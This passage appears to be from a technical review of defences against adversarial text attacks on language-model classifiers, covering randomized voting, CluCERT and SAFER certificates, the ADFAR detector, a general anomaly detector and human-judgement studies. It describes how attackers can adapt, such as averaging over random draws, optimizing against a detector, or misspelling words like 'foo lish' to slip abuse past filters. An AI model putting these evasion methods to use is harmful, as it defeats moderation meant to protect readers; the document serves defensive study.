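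An attacker could correct for this by testing each candidate text on many draws and submitting only one that fools most of them. A similar averaging method, using gradients, defeated random resizing of images. An attacker who knows about the sampling can also ignore it and submit texts made against the undefended classifier. This left BERT with the lower accuracy of 74.4% on IMDB. The two tests used different numbers of texts and samples, so the gap between their results isn't exact. Still, the higher success rates from the first test are the safer guide to what an informed attacker could achieve.

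### Certificates for large language models

Neither voting nor masking requires access to a model's internals, so both can work with a large language model accessed through an API. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to ChatGPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

CluCERT uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only a fixed number of them. It makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text by replacing random words with synonyms. It then groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers to the copies in that group. The certificate requires the winning label to lead every other label by more than 2γΔ, where Δ is the same quantity as in RanMASK and γ is the highest probability that an altered word changes the answer when it remains in the copy.

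CluCERT's average certificate covered changes to 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 words on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. Wang, Jin and colleagues also attacked Vicuna, a small open model, with DeepWordBug. On AG News, CluCERT had a clean accuracy of 84.3% and an attack success rate of 26.9%, which gives a robust accuracy of about 62%, compared with about 47% for RanMASK.

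The certificates are weaker than they appear. They cover the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and may affect which words the shortening keeps. CluCERT also sets γ to the winning label's vote share, although γ is defined as a worst case.

A more basic problem is that the formula for Δ requires the copies of the original and the altered text to be identical whenever the random step removes every altered word. That is true if the step leaves a blank, but CluCERT puts in a synonym of the word that was there, and "thoughtful" and "polite", the pair in its opening example, don't have the same synonyms. SAFER handles this with its overlap term, but CluCERT has no equivalent, so its numbers are useful for comparing methods but aren't a guarantee.

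### What the copies cost

The classifier has to run once for every copy, so the cost of these defences grows directly with the number of copies.

| Method | How it makes each copy | Copies per text |
|---|---|---|
| Random Substitution Encoding | Random synonyms | 1 |
| Lexicon model of El Lel and colleagues | Random words from the training data | 9 |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | Random synonyms | 25, plus the submitted text |
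| Sample Shielding | Keeps 30% of the words | 100, or 30 against informed attackers |
| RanMASK | Hides a fixed share of the words | 100 in attack tests, 5,000 to certify |
| CluCERT | Random synonyms in a shortened text | 1,000 |
| SAFER | Random synonyms | 5,000 to certify |

Large numbers of copies are needed mainly for certificates, and a service that needs only a label can use far fewer. The accuracy of Randomized Substitution and Vote levelled off at about ten copies, and that of Sample Shielding at about 50 on AG News and 90 on IMDB. The copies are independent, so a graphics processor can process many at once, and the user's waiting time grows more slowly than the total computation. A service that uses a large language model also pays a fee for every copy. CluCERT prepares its copies about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that uses the language model itself to fill the gaps,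 but the model still has to classify the copies that remain after grouping.

Live attacks multiply the computation again. TextFooler makes 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so 100 copies per query would require 113,400 runs of the classifier for one review. Rusert and Srinivasan therefore cut their test against informed attackers to 100 texts and 30 samples. In ordinary use, all the voting methods process every text in full, even though few of the texts a service receives are adversarial.

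## Randomizing only the texts that a detector flags

ADFAR (Anomaly Detection with Frequency-Aware Randomization) randomizes a text only if a detector has flagged it. Bao and colleagues designed it this way because they consider it impractical to lose accuracy on clean texts to protect against an attack that may never happen.

### One network with two outputs

ADFAR's classifier and detector share a single BERT. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each text and computes a vector for it, h₀, whose 768 numbers summarize the whole text. Two small output layers, known as heads, use this vector:

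p_c = softmax(W_c h₀ + b_c)

p_d = softmax(W_d h₀ + b_d)

The first head gives the probability of each label, such as positive or negative. The second gives the probabilities that the text is normal and that it is adversarial. Training sets the weights W and constants b. The detector adds 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters to BERT's 110 million. DISP, which marks suspicious words and repairs them, brings the total to 330 million.

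To build the training data, Bao and colleagues attack the original training texts with TextFooler and add the altered versions. They then randomize every text in this enlarged set and add the results. A film review can therefore appear in four versions: as written, attacked, randomized, and attacked then randomized. The classifier head trains on all four because it may have to label any of them. The detector head trains only on the two that are not randomized, which makes sense because ADFAR never needs to check a text it has already randomized.

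Both heads train at the same time, and the network minimizes the sum of their losses. If y is the correct label and d records whether the text is normal or adversarial, the loss for one text is

loss = −log p_c(y) − log p_d(d)

If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the correct detector answer 0.9, the two losses are 0.51 and 0.11, so there is more to gain from improving the label prediction. The two tasks partly conflict, since an attacked review and its original should fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary but on opposite sides of the detector's. A vector of 768 numbers can meet both requirements because the two boundaries can run in different directions.

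Once trained, ADFAR handles a new text as follows.

1. BERT processes the text once and produces both a label and a detector answer.
2. If the detector answers "normal", ADFAR returns that label.
3. If the detector answers "adversarial", ADFAR discards the label, randomizes the text, runs BERT again and returns the second label.

There is only one random copy and no vote, so the second label can vary.

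The detector was fairly accurate. On 500 normal and 500 adversarial MR reviews, it had a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 90.1%, so it wrongly flagged about 46 (9%) of the normal reviews. On SST-2, its recall was 90.0% and its precision was 88.0%, so it wrongly flagged about 12% of the normal texts.

Bao and colleagues compared this with DISP by counting a text as flagged if DISP marked at least one word in it. DISP caught more of the adversarial texts, 92.0% on MR and 94.2% on SST-2, but its precision of 68.0% on MR implies that it also flagged 43% of the normal reviews. Word-by-word detection has this problem because every word is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly marks 3% of normal words, it will mark at least one word in 46% of normal 20-word texts.

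Two of the printed figures for DISP must be wrong. Its F1 on MR is printed as 13.2%, but its precision and recall give 78.2%. Its precision on SST-2 is printed as 39.5%, which would require about 721 false positives when there were only 500 normal texts. The printed F1 of 72.9% fits a precision of 59.5%, so the first digit is probably a misprint. Even with these corrections, ADFAR is the better detector, with an F1 of 86.9% on MR and 88.9% on SST-2.

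### Choosing which words to replace, and with what

The randomizer favours common words in two ways: it replaces rare words first, and it prefers common substitutes. It works in five steps.

1. Select every word with a count below 200 in a public word-frequency list. About 5,500 of the list's 50,000 words are this rare.
2. Add other words at random until the selection makes up 30% of the text.
3. Remove function words such as "the" from the selection.
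4. For each remaining word, find the 20 nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings designed to bring synonyms together.
5. Keep the 10 most frequent neighbours and substitute one of them at random.

In a 20-word review, the first two steps select six words. If two of them are rare and two of the other four are function words, the randomizer replaces only four words, or 20% of the text.

The printed algorithm differs from this description in the last step. It creates the list of 10 frequent neighbours but then draws the substitute from all 20, so the shorter list has no effect. In the prose, Bao and colleagues describe drawing from a set chosen for both close meaning and high frequency. The prose is more likely to be right, because adding the frequency rule for substitutes improved accuracy in their tests, which it couldn't have done if the program had ignored the shorter list.

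Replacing rare words first helps because word-level attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, as Mozes and colleagues had found. Suppose an attacker has altered three words of a 20-word review. If the defender picked six words purely at random, the chance of including all three would be

C(17, 3) / C(20, 6) = 680 / 38,760 ≈ 1.8%

If all three are rare, ADFAR's first step will certainly select them. The random words still help, because some of the attacker's substitutes will be common enough to escape the first step, and because the randomness makes the classifier's scores harder for the attacker to interpret.

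Common substitutes help because they appear in many more contexts in a language model's training data, and the model tends to handle them more reliably. This also benefits normal texts that the detector flags by mistake. The randomizer may also restore a word that TextFooler replaced, by chance. TextFooler picks its substitutes from the same kind of embedding table, so the original word is often a near neighbour of the new one. If the original is also more common, it has a good chance of being among the ten candidates.

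The randomized texts are not always grammatical. One review contains the phrases "a film that challenge ranking" and "as thinking provoking as it is funny", but it is still obviously praise.

Bao and colleagues chose the settings by trial. As they raised the share of selected words from 5% to 50%, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose until the share reached 30% and then declined. Selecting rare words first improved both clean and robust accuracy. They also tried between 5 and 50 neighbours per word and found that 20 worked best. For randomizing the training texts, selecting 25% of the words worked best. They list only training and test texts for each dataset, so they may have tuned these settings on the test texts, which would make the final scores look slightly too good.

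### Accuracy under attack in the 2021 comparison

Bao and colleagues published ADFAR in August 2021. Using BERT as the victim classifier, they compared it with the defences DISP, SAFER and adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. Each pair in the table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under TextFooler, in percent, averaged over five runs.

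| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | DISP | SAFER | ADFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.2 / 16.9 | 85.6 / 34.6 | 82.0 / 42.2 | 79.0 / 55.4 | 86.6 / 66.0 |
| SST-2 | 93.1 / 39.8 | 92.6 / 48.8 | 91.6 / 70.4 | 91.3 / 75.6 | 92.4 / 75.6 |
| IMDB | 92.4 / 12.4 | 92.2 / 34.2 | 91.7 / 82.0 | 91.3 / 88.1 | 92.8 / 89.2 |
| MNLI | 84.0 / 11.3 | 82.3 / 33.4 | 76.3 / 35.1 | 82.1 / 54.7 | 82.6 / 67.8 |

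ADFAR clearly leads in robust accuracy on MR and MNLI, but it is only about one point ahead of SAFER on IMDB. It loses only 0.7 points of clean accuracy on SST-2 and 1.4 on MNLI. Its small gains in clean accuracy on MR and IMDB may be chance, since the 0.4 points on MR correspond to about four reviews in a thousand.

The comparison's figure of 75.6% for ADFAR's robust accuracy on SST-2 is doubtful. It is identical to SAFER's result, so it may be a copying error, and elsewhere in the paper Bao and colleagues give 73.8% for what appears to be the same experiment. If 73.8% is correct, SAFER did better on this dataset. Wang and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the comparison in 2022 with an extended version of ADFAR. SAFER scored 75.1% on SST-2 and the extended version scored 72.3%, which makes 73.8% more believable for the original.

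ADFAR also had an advantage over SAFER and DISP because it had trained on texts altered by TextFooler, the attack used in the test. Bao and colleagues therefore also tested it against PWWS and a genetic attack, which combines and mutates altered texts over several generations. On MR, ADFAR raised robust accuracy from 34.2% to 74.2% under PWWS and from 21.3% to 70.4% under the genetic attack. On SST-2, it raised robust accuracy from 54.3% to 80.5% and from 38.7% to 72.2%, respectively. These results are encouraging, but both attacks replace words with synonyms, as TextFooler does, so they are fairly similar to the attack used in training.

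The method also worked with other networks. Under TextFooler on MR, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 30.4% to 71.0% and ELECTRA's from 33.6% to 71.2%. RoBERTa lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy, and ELECTRA gained 0.3.

ADFAR was the fastest of the three dedicated defences. On one graphics card, classifying an MR review took 15.7 milliseconds with plain BERT, 18.1 with ADFAR, 27.6 with SAFER and 38.9 with DISP. But ADFAR's speed depends on how many texts it flags, because each flagged text needs a second run of BERT. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, second runs would add about 1.4 milliseconds per normal review, so the 18.1 milliseconds was probably measured on mostly normal reviews. If every review were adversarial and the detector flagged 84% of them, the average would be at least 15.7 × 1.84 = 28.9 milliseconds, slightly longer than SAFER's.

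### What the detector saves and what it costs

Bao and colleagues added the parts one at a time and attacked each version with TextFooler to measure each part's contribution. The pairs again show clean and robust accuracy in percent.

| System | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 / 16.9 | 93.1 / 39.8 |
| With adversarial training | 85.6 / 34.6 | 92.6 / 48.8 |
| With randomization of every text added | 85.0 / 72.8 | 90.6 / 82.6 |
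| With the detector added (full ADFAR) | 86.6 / 66.0 | 92.3 / 73.8 |

Randomization provides most of the protection, adding 38.2 points of robust accuracy on MR and 33.8 on SST-2. Using the detector to randomize only flagged texts, rather than every text, lowers robust accuracy by 6.8 points on MR and 8.8 on SST-2, but raises clean accuracy by 1.6 and 1.7 points, respectively.

Part of the loss comes from adversarial texts that the detector misses, which never go through the randomizer. But the loss is larger on SST-2, where the detector had the higher recall on stored examples, so misses on those examples can't explain all of it. A live attacker can try many altered versions of a text and needs only one that gets a wrong label without triggering the detector. ADFAR also returns steady scores for queries that the detector doesn't flag, and these scores help the attacker rank the words. Bao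 and colleagues don't measure these effects separately.

Whether the detector is worth having depends on how much of the traffic is adversarial. Let a be the share of texts that come from an attacker. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy

Let ΔC be the clean accuracy that the detector saves and ΔR the robust accuracy that it costs. The detector improves overall accuracy when

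(1 − a) ΔC > a ΔR

which is the same as

a < ΔC / (ΔC + ΔR)

For MR, the limit is 1.6 / (1.6 + 6.8) ≈ 19%. For SST-2, it is 1.7 / (1.7 + 8.8) ≈ 16%, or about 20% with the other pair of figures for ADFAR (92.4% and 75.6%).

For example, if 500 out of 10,000 film reviews come from an attacker, ADFAR labels about 8,557 correctly, compared with 8,439 for randomizing every review. If 3,000 come from an attacker, ADFAR labels 8,042 correctly, compared with 8,134 for randomizing every review.

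These limits assume that all mistakes are equally bad, which is often false. If letting an attacker succeed is ten times as bad as mislabelling a normal text, ΔR counts ten times as much and the limit for MR falls to 1.6 / (1.6 + 68) ≈ 2.3%. The proportion of adversarial texts that a spam filter receives could easily be higher than that.

The calculation also assumes that every attacker behaves like TextFooler and that each attack counts as one text. An attack sends a hundred or more queries before it finishes, so finished attack texts can make up a much smaller share of the traffic than attackers' queries do. Small errors in clean accuracy also change the limits substantially. If the detector saved 1.0 point on MR instead of 1.6, the limit would be 13%, and if it saved 2.2 points, it would be 24%.

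Leaving normal texts unchanged may not be the only reason the full system loses less clean accuracy than randomizing every text does. On MR, its clean accuracy is a point higher than that of adversarial training, which randomizes nothing when it classifies a text. That difference must come from the extra training data, the second training task or chance. If it comes from the training, a service that trained the network with both heads and randomized every text might lose less clean accuracy than the ablation suggests.

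### Much weaker results in an outside test

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) tested ADFAR with its official code and found that it gave far less protection. They were comparing it with their own defence, ATINTER, which uses the language model T5 to rewrite each text before classification. They trained T5 to recover the original texts from versions that TextFooler had fully or partly altered.

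They report the share of attacks that fail, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The table gives this share for TextFooler, along with clean accuracy, both in percent.

| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, ADFAR | Failed attacks, undefended | Failed attacks, SAFER | Failed attacks, ADFAR | Failed attacks, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 84.2 | 82.4 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 |
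| SST-2 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 19.5 | 24.0 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 78.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 16.1 |
| AG News | 94.9 | 92.4 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 58.3 | 73.0 |

Multiplying ADFAR's clean accuracy of 82.4% on MR by 0.175 gives a robust accuracy of 14.4%, compared with the 66.0% that Bao and colleagues measured. ADFAR also lost 1.8 to 5.4 points of clean accuracy, so the results don't support the claim that it protects classifiers without reducing performance either.

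The attack in this test was stronger, leaving undefended BERT with a robust accuracy of about 4% on SST-2, compared with 39.8% in the earlier experiment. Gupta and colleagues set no limit on queries, but that probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since TextFooler averaged only 115 queries per text against ADFAR on SST-2. On MR, undefended BERT's two scores are much closer, at 9.0% and 16.9%, so a stronger attack doesn't easily explain why ADFAR did so much worse there.

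The results for PWWS differ just as much, although both groups ran it with the same open-source toolkit, TextAttack. On MR, Gupta and colleagues found that 23.0% of PWWS attacks failed against ADFAR, compared with 18.7% against plain BERT. ADFAR made some other attacks more successful. The share of failed attacks on MR fell from 38.4% to 31.4% for BAE and from 37.3% to 26.0% for TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word substitutions.

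Mistakes in setting up the code might explain some of this. The official code handles only single texts with two possible labels, so Gupta and colleagues had to modify it for AG News and MNLI. But the gap is very large on MR, the dataset the code's instructions are written for. SAFER did badly too, which suggests that differences in how the two groups ran their attacks matter more than any fault specific to ADFAR. The ranking is more consistent than the numbers, since ADFAR resisted TextFooler better than SAFER and adversarial training did on all four datasets in the outside test.

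The lower figures also change how common attacks must be for ADFAR to be worth using. On MR, ADFAR lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by about 5.4 points. By the same reasoning as before, it improves on plain BERT only if more than 1.8 / (1.8 + 5.4) = 25% of texts come from an attacker. On AG News, where it gives much more protection, the threshold is about 6%.

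## One detector for many kinds of attack

ADFAR's designers trained its detector only on texts that TextFooler had altered, but the operators of a real service can't know which attack they will face. Wang and colleagues, a group that includes ADFAR's designers, therefore built a general anomaly detector to catch attacks of any kind. It is a separate BERT with one small output layer, which turns the vector for the whole text into a probability that the text is adversarial.

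The detector was trained on normal texts from MR, SST-2, IMDB and MNLI and on attacked versions of those texts produced by DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SCPN. SCPN rewrites whole sentences in a different grammatical form. In one review, it turned "You don't have to know about music" into a question beginning "Why don't you know about music".

### Results on seven attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on 500 normal and 500 adversarial texts for each attack and dataset. They added three attacks that were not used in training: TextBugger, Alzantot (a genetic attack) and an attack that writes new sentences with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Each pair in the table gives F1 followed by recall, in percent. The two sentence-level attacks can't handle texts as long as IMDB reviews.

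| Attack | What it changes | In the training data | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters | Yes | 98.9 / 98.1 | 97.5 / 98.4 | 96.0 / 93.9 | 92.6 / 97.8 |
| TextBugger | Letters and words | No | 95.9 / 92.4 | 95.4 / 92.4 | 92.8 / 87.9 | 89.4 / 91.6 |
| TextFooler | Words | Yes | 88.0 / 81.8 | 90.3 / 89.6 | 89.4 / 83.2 | 87.4 / 88.0 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | Yes | 83.5 / 75.3 | 88.7 / 83.6 | 91.2 / 86.7 | 87.2 / 87.6 |
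| Alzantot | Words | No | 86.7 / 79.8 | 85.0 / 76.2 | 81.3 / 70.9 | 86.4 / 86.2 |
| SCPN | Sentences | Yes | 95.0 / 94.3 | 95.1 / 98.3 | – | 90.0 / 93.6 |
| GAN | Sentences | No | 89.2 / 83.9 | 88.9 / 86.7 | – | 85.2 / 84.2 |

Misspellings are the easiest to detect and word substitutions the hardest. The detector does fairly well on the new attacks, but it misses 29% of the IMDB reviews that Alzantot altered. BERT-Attack chooses substitutes that fit the context, but the detector spots its texts about as well as TextFooler's.

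The new attacks use different algorithms but make the same kinds of change as those in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that it matters little, because attacks of the same type produce similar texts. Detectors can do much worse when the type differs, as Tuck and Verma found when they trained one on misspellings and tested it on word substitutions. The general detector probably owes much of its range to training on letter, word and sentence changes.

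The general detector also had a higher F1 than specialized detectors, each trained on a single attack, in 10 of 15 comparisons. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that all adversarial texts share some unnatural features. But the general detector also had far more training examples, and three of the four datasets are film reviews. On MR, it beat the specialized detector for all four attacks, but its training data may have included some of MR's test sentences, because SST-2 draws on the same collection of sentences.

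### Why misspellings need fewer examples

To find out how many examples a detector needs, Wang and colleagues trained specialized detectors on equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts. Accuracy against DeepWordBug rose from 72.7% to 95.0% within the first 100 adversarial examples and then levelled off. Against TextFooler, accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 74.6% over the same range and kept improving noticeably until the detector had 4,000 examples.

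The likely reason is that BERT splits almost every misspelling, such as "blsend", into fragments that rarely occur together. A detector that has learned to spot these unusual combinations can recognize misspellings of words it never saw in training.

"Mixtures of mockery and ballad" contains only ordinary words, but they are combined oddly, since reviewers don't normally praise a film for its mockery or for "ballad" in the singular. Learning that this phrase is odd doesn't help the detector much with the next one, which may have a wrong verb form or a synonym used in the wrong sense. The detector needs many examples to learn enough about which words normally go together.

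### How many alarms would be right

Half of the texts in these tests were adversarial, so the precision would again be much lower in real use. On SST-2 texts altered by TextFooler, the detector had a recall of 89.6% and a precision of 91.1%. It caught 448 of the 500 adversarial texts and flagged 448 / 0.911 ≈ 492 texts in total, so 44 of the flagged texts were normal, which is a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

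Let a be the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is

a r / (a r + (1 − a) f)

If one text in a hundred is adversarial, this gives

0.01 × 0.896 / (0.01 × 0.896 + 0.99 × 0.088) ≈ 9.3%

More than nine in ten alarms would be for normal texts. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, a tenth of its measured value.

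The measured false-alarm rate is itself uncertain. It depends only on the normal texts, so it should be about the same for every attack. On MNLI it is about 13% in every test, but on SST-2 the printed figures imply rates from 1.3% in the TextBugger test to 8.8% in the TextFooler test. The sampling error for 500 texts is about one percentage point, so the tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the choice of normal texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, about 42% of the alarms would be correct.

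A companion paper from the same group points to the higher end. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a separate detector for each attack and dataset. Each detector first learned to recognize texts randomly changed in the style of the attack, whether or not they fooled the classifier, and then learned from successful attacks. Against TextFooler on SST-2, the detector caught 90.6% of the adversarial texts but flagged 18.9% of the normal ones. If one text in a hundred were adversarial, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right.

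False alarms matter less if the system randomly rewrites flagged texts, as ADFAR does, instead of blocking them. A service that blocked them would block between 1% and 20% of legitimate texts like those in SST-2, depending on which of these figures is right.

### Attacks that must stay below the alarm

Wang and colleagues also used the detector to restrict attackers. They call its output the degree of anomaly:

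Degree(x) = P(adversarial | x)

An attack now has to change the label, meet its usual limits on similarity, and satisfy Degree(x′) < 0.5.

The new condition catches faults that the usual ones miss. An attack changed the start of a review from "So aggressively cheery" to "Thereby powerfully cheery". The sentence similarity was 86.6%, and a grammar checker found no new errors, but the degree of anomaly was 92.9%. In another review, "couldn't have done any better" became "couldn't have done any best". The grammar checker missed this too, and the degree of anomaly was 97.6%.

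Despite its name, the measure is nearly binary. In a test on 1,000 texts, almost all the scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. The exact threshold is therefore unimportant, but the score can't be used to tell which of two suspicious texts reads worse.

The table gives the attack success rate against BERT without and with the condition, in percent.

| Dataset | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
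|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 82.3 → 8.9 | 80.4 → 39.8 | 84.7 → 15.4 |
| SST-2 | 78.6 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 35.9 | 87.3 → 11.7 |
| IMDB | 74.5 → 28.6 | 86.6 → 41.9 | 87.4 → 18.2 |
| MNLI | 76.8 → 33.5 | 86.5 → 45.4 | 89.8 → 20.5 |

RoBERTa and ELECTRA gave similar results on MR, where TextFooler's success rate fell to 36.9% and 34.6%, respectively. The detectors in the companion paper had a similar effect.

TextFooler evades the detector much more often when it can check its texts against it. Out of 1,000 MR reviews that BERT labels correctly, the ordinary attack changes the label of 804. The detector misses 18.2% of such texts, so about 146 would go undetected. When the attack takes the detector into account during its search, 398 change the label and go undetected.

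BERT-Attack shows the opposite pattern. It flips 847 reviews out of 1,000, and the detector misses 24.7% of its texts, so about 209 would get through without any effort to evade detection. Under the new condition, only 154 do. On SST-2, the number falls from about 143 to 117. The search probably rejects every intermediate text that the detector flags, so it can't pass through a conspicuous version to reach an inconspicuous one. An attacker could do better by running the ordinary attack and keeping the texts the detector misses, so the constrained success rates are not an upper limit on what someone with access to the detector could achieve.

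The condition is itself a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it directly. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposed testing the constraints on attacks by attacking the constraints themselves.

### Are the classifiers sturdier than they seemed?

Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT and related models are more robust than the attack papers claimed. They argue that an adversarial text is supposed to look normal and that most of the texts that fool these classifiers don't.

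The conclusion depends on equating being flagged by a trained detector with being unnatural, but a detector may learn traces of an attack that no reader would notice. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed people a mixture of real MR sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, and asked which ones a computer had changed. People were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The general detector was 88.8% accurate on the same attack and dataset. The samples differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the detector picks up much that people miss.

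Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules by setting its similarity thresholds at the level where people agreed, on average, that a change preserved the meaning, and by adding a grammar checker. With this stricter version, called TFAdjusted, people's accuracy at spotting altered texts fell to 58.8%. The attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. These results are better evidence that classifiers are robust than the degree of anomaly is, because the limits come from people's judgements. A few harmless-looking changes still worked, such as replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which turned a negative label positive.

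TFAdjusted also shows that machines can detect attacks far better than people can. People could barely tell its MR sentences from real ones, while RTD-Guard caught all of its AG News texts (listed as TF-adj in RTD-Guard's tests) at a 10% false-alarm rate.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that the version of TextFooler they ran wrongly compared each altered text with the one before it instead of the original, so the meaning could drift a little at every step. Correcting this reduced the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

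Their main claim is more drastic: between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning. They showed crowd workers single substitutions in context, and the workers at least somewhat agreed that the meaning survived in 24% of TextFooler's. An attack counts as valid only if every substitution in it does, so its estimated chance of being valid is

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the chance that one substitution is acceptable. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance.

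This standard is too strict for judging a classifier, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly favourable. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked people to judge the sentiment of altered IMDB reviews. Of the TextFooler texts that had fooled RoBERTa, 93% kept their original sentiment, so most of TextFooler's successes there were real errors by the classifier, even if the wording was clumsy.

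### Attackers who don't care how the text reads

Whether clumsy wording should count against an attack also depends on what the attacker wants. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, point out that someone posting abuse needs the message to pass the filter and reach its readers, neither of which requires the text to look untouched. They wrote a crude attack based on real users' tricks, such as writing "foolish" as "foo lish" or "foo1ish", or adding a few friendly words at the end. On hateful tweets it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 18 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78.

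On this view, a classifier that fails on unnatural texts is still fragile. But the argument doesn't weaken the case for detection, since an abusive post that a detector blocks never reaches anyone. Detectors also learn to recognise crude misspellings fastest. However, ordinary tweets are full of slang and typing errors, so a detector trained on film reviews might raise many more false alarms on them. Wang and colleagues did not test their detector on such texts.

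Chen and colleagues' other results give some support to the idea that classifiers can withstand attacks. On a collection of spam and legitimate emails, none of the attacks they list succeeded more than 2.2% of the time, even when the text did not have to look natural.

### What people notice

In the largest study of human judgements, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word-level attacks. The participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. With equal numbers of altered and original texts, their accuracy would be about 69%, almost exactly what Morris and colleagues had found.

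Some attacks seem to be hard for both people and the general detector to spot. Participants were least suspicious of a faster version of Alzantot, at 46.5%, and the detector missed Alzantot more often than any other attack on SST-2 and IMDB. BERT-Attack, at 63.9%, looked no more natural to people than TextFooler, at 61.5%.

Whether participants suspected that a computer had altered a text depended much more on its clarity than on its grammar. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. They were less likely to suspect a text if they thought it contained grammatical errors, perhaps because people often make such errors.

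Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical wherever people check the texts, but the base rate of adversarial texts makes this doubtful. If one text in a hundred were adversarial, a moderator who performed like the study's participants would flag about 60 of the 100 adversarial texts in a batch of 10,000, along with about 2,120 of the 9,900 normal ones. Fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. The participants also knew that some of the texts had been altered, whereas ordinary readers aren't looking for alterations.

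Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews but only 71.9% of the altered ones. The figure was 85.9% for reviews altered by TextFooler but 55.4%, close to guessing, for those altered by BAE. Many of BAE's "successes" were therefore reviews whose sentiment had become unclear or had changed.

### The texts that get past the detector

Wang and colleagues regard the undetected adversarial texts as the real danger. To check that these texts are more natural, they took 200 that TextFooler had made for SST-2 and plotted the detector's internal vectors for them in two dimensions, where they lay close to those of normal texts. But the detector uses these same vectors to make its decision, so any text it fails to flag will tend to lie near the normal ones. The plot would look much the same if the undetected texts were gibberish that the detector had misjudged. Wang and colleagues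 did not have human readers judge the texts, which is the only way to settle the question.

They suggest training the detector on the texts it missed, attacking it again, and repeating the process. Each round would presumably remove the easiest ways to evade the detector, but it might also lead to more false alarms, since the remaining adversarial texts would increasingly resemble normal ones.

Replacing words one at a time may limit how natural an attack can be. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 people to alter reviews under this rule while preserving the meaning and grammar. In most comparisons, independent raters found no significant difference in naturalness between the human attacks and the automatic ones.

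Large language models can rewrite text without going word by word. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) notes that anyone can now ask a chatbot for a misleading rewrite, which used to require advanced machine learning. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people judged how realistically statements followed from short summaries of the original accounts. They rated rewrites by people as less realistic than the originals, but not rewrites by language models. The general detector was trained on the awkward output of four attacks published between 2018 and 2020, so such fluent rewrites may show few of the faults it learned to detect.

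## Synonyms, inserted words, masked-word guesses and back-translation compared

Randomization doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so it could also work on adversarial texts that look natural enough to pass a detector. Wang and colleagues tested it separately from their detector, using four ways of rewriting a text. They rewrote each text once before classifying it, whereas SAFER and similar defences vote over many copies. The victim classifier was BERT trained on SST-2, and the attacks were DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the sentence rewriter SCPN.

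### The four rewrites

Wang and colleagues illustrate the rewrites with a review of a "gorgeous, high-spirited musical from India" that "exquisitely blends music, dance, song ...".

Synonym substitution replaces a random 25% of the words, each with a random synonym from WordNet. In the example, "gorgeous" becomes "wonderful", "drama" becomes "theatre" and "music" becomes "euphony", which matches only one sense of "music".

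Adverb insertion puts a random adverb from a list of neutral ones before a verb, which shouldn't change the opinion in the review. The musical now "exquisitely newly blends" its ingredients, so the wording is odd but the review is still positive.

Masked-word guessing hides part of the text and uses a masked language model to fill the gap. Wang and colleagues describe it as replacing one random element, but four words change in their example, where "India" becomes "China" and a list becomes "music, drama, drama, and romantic drama".

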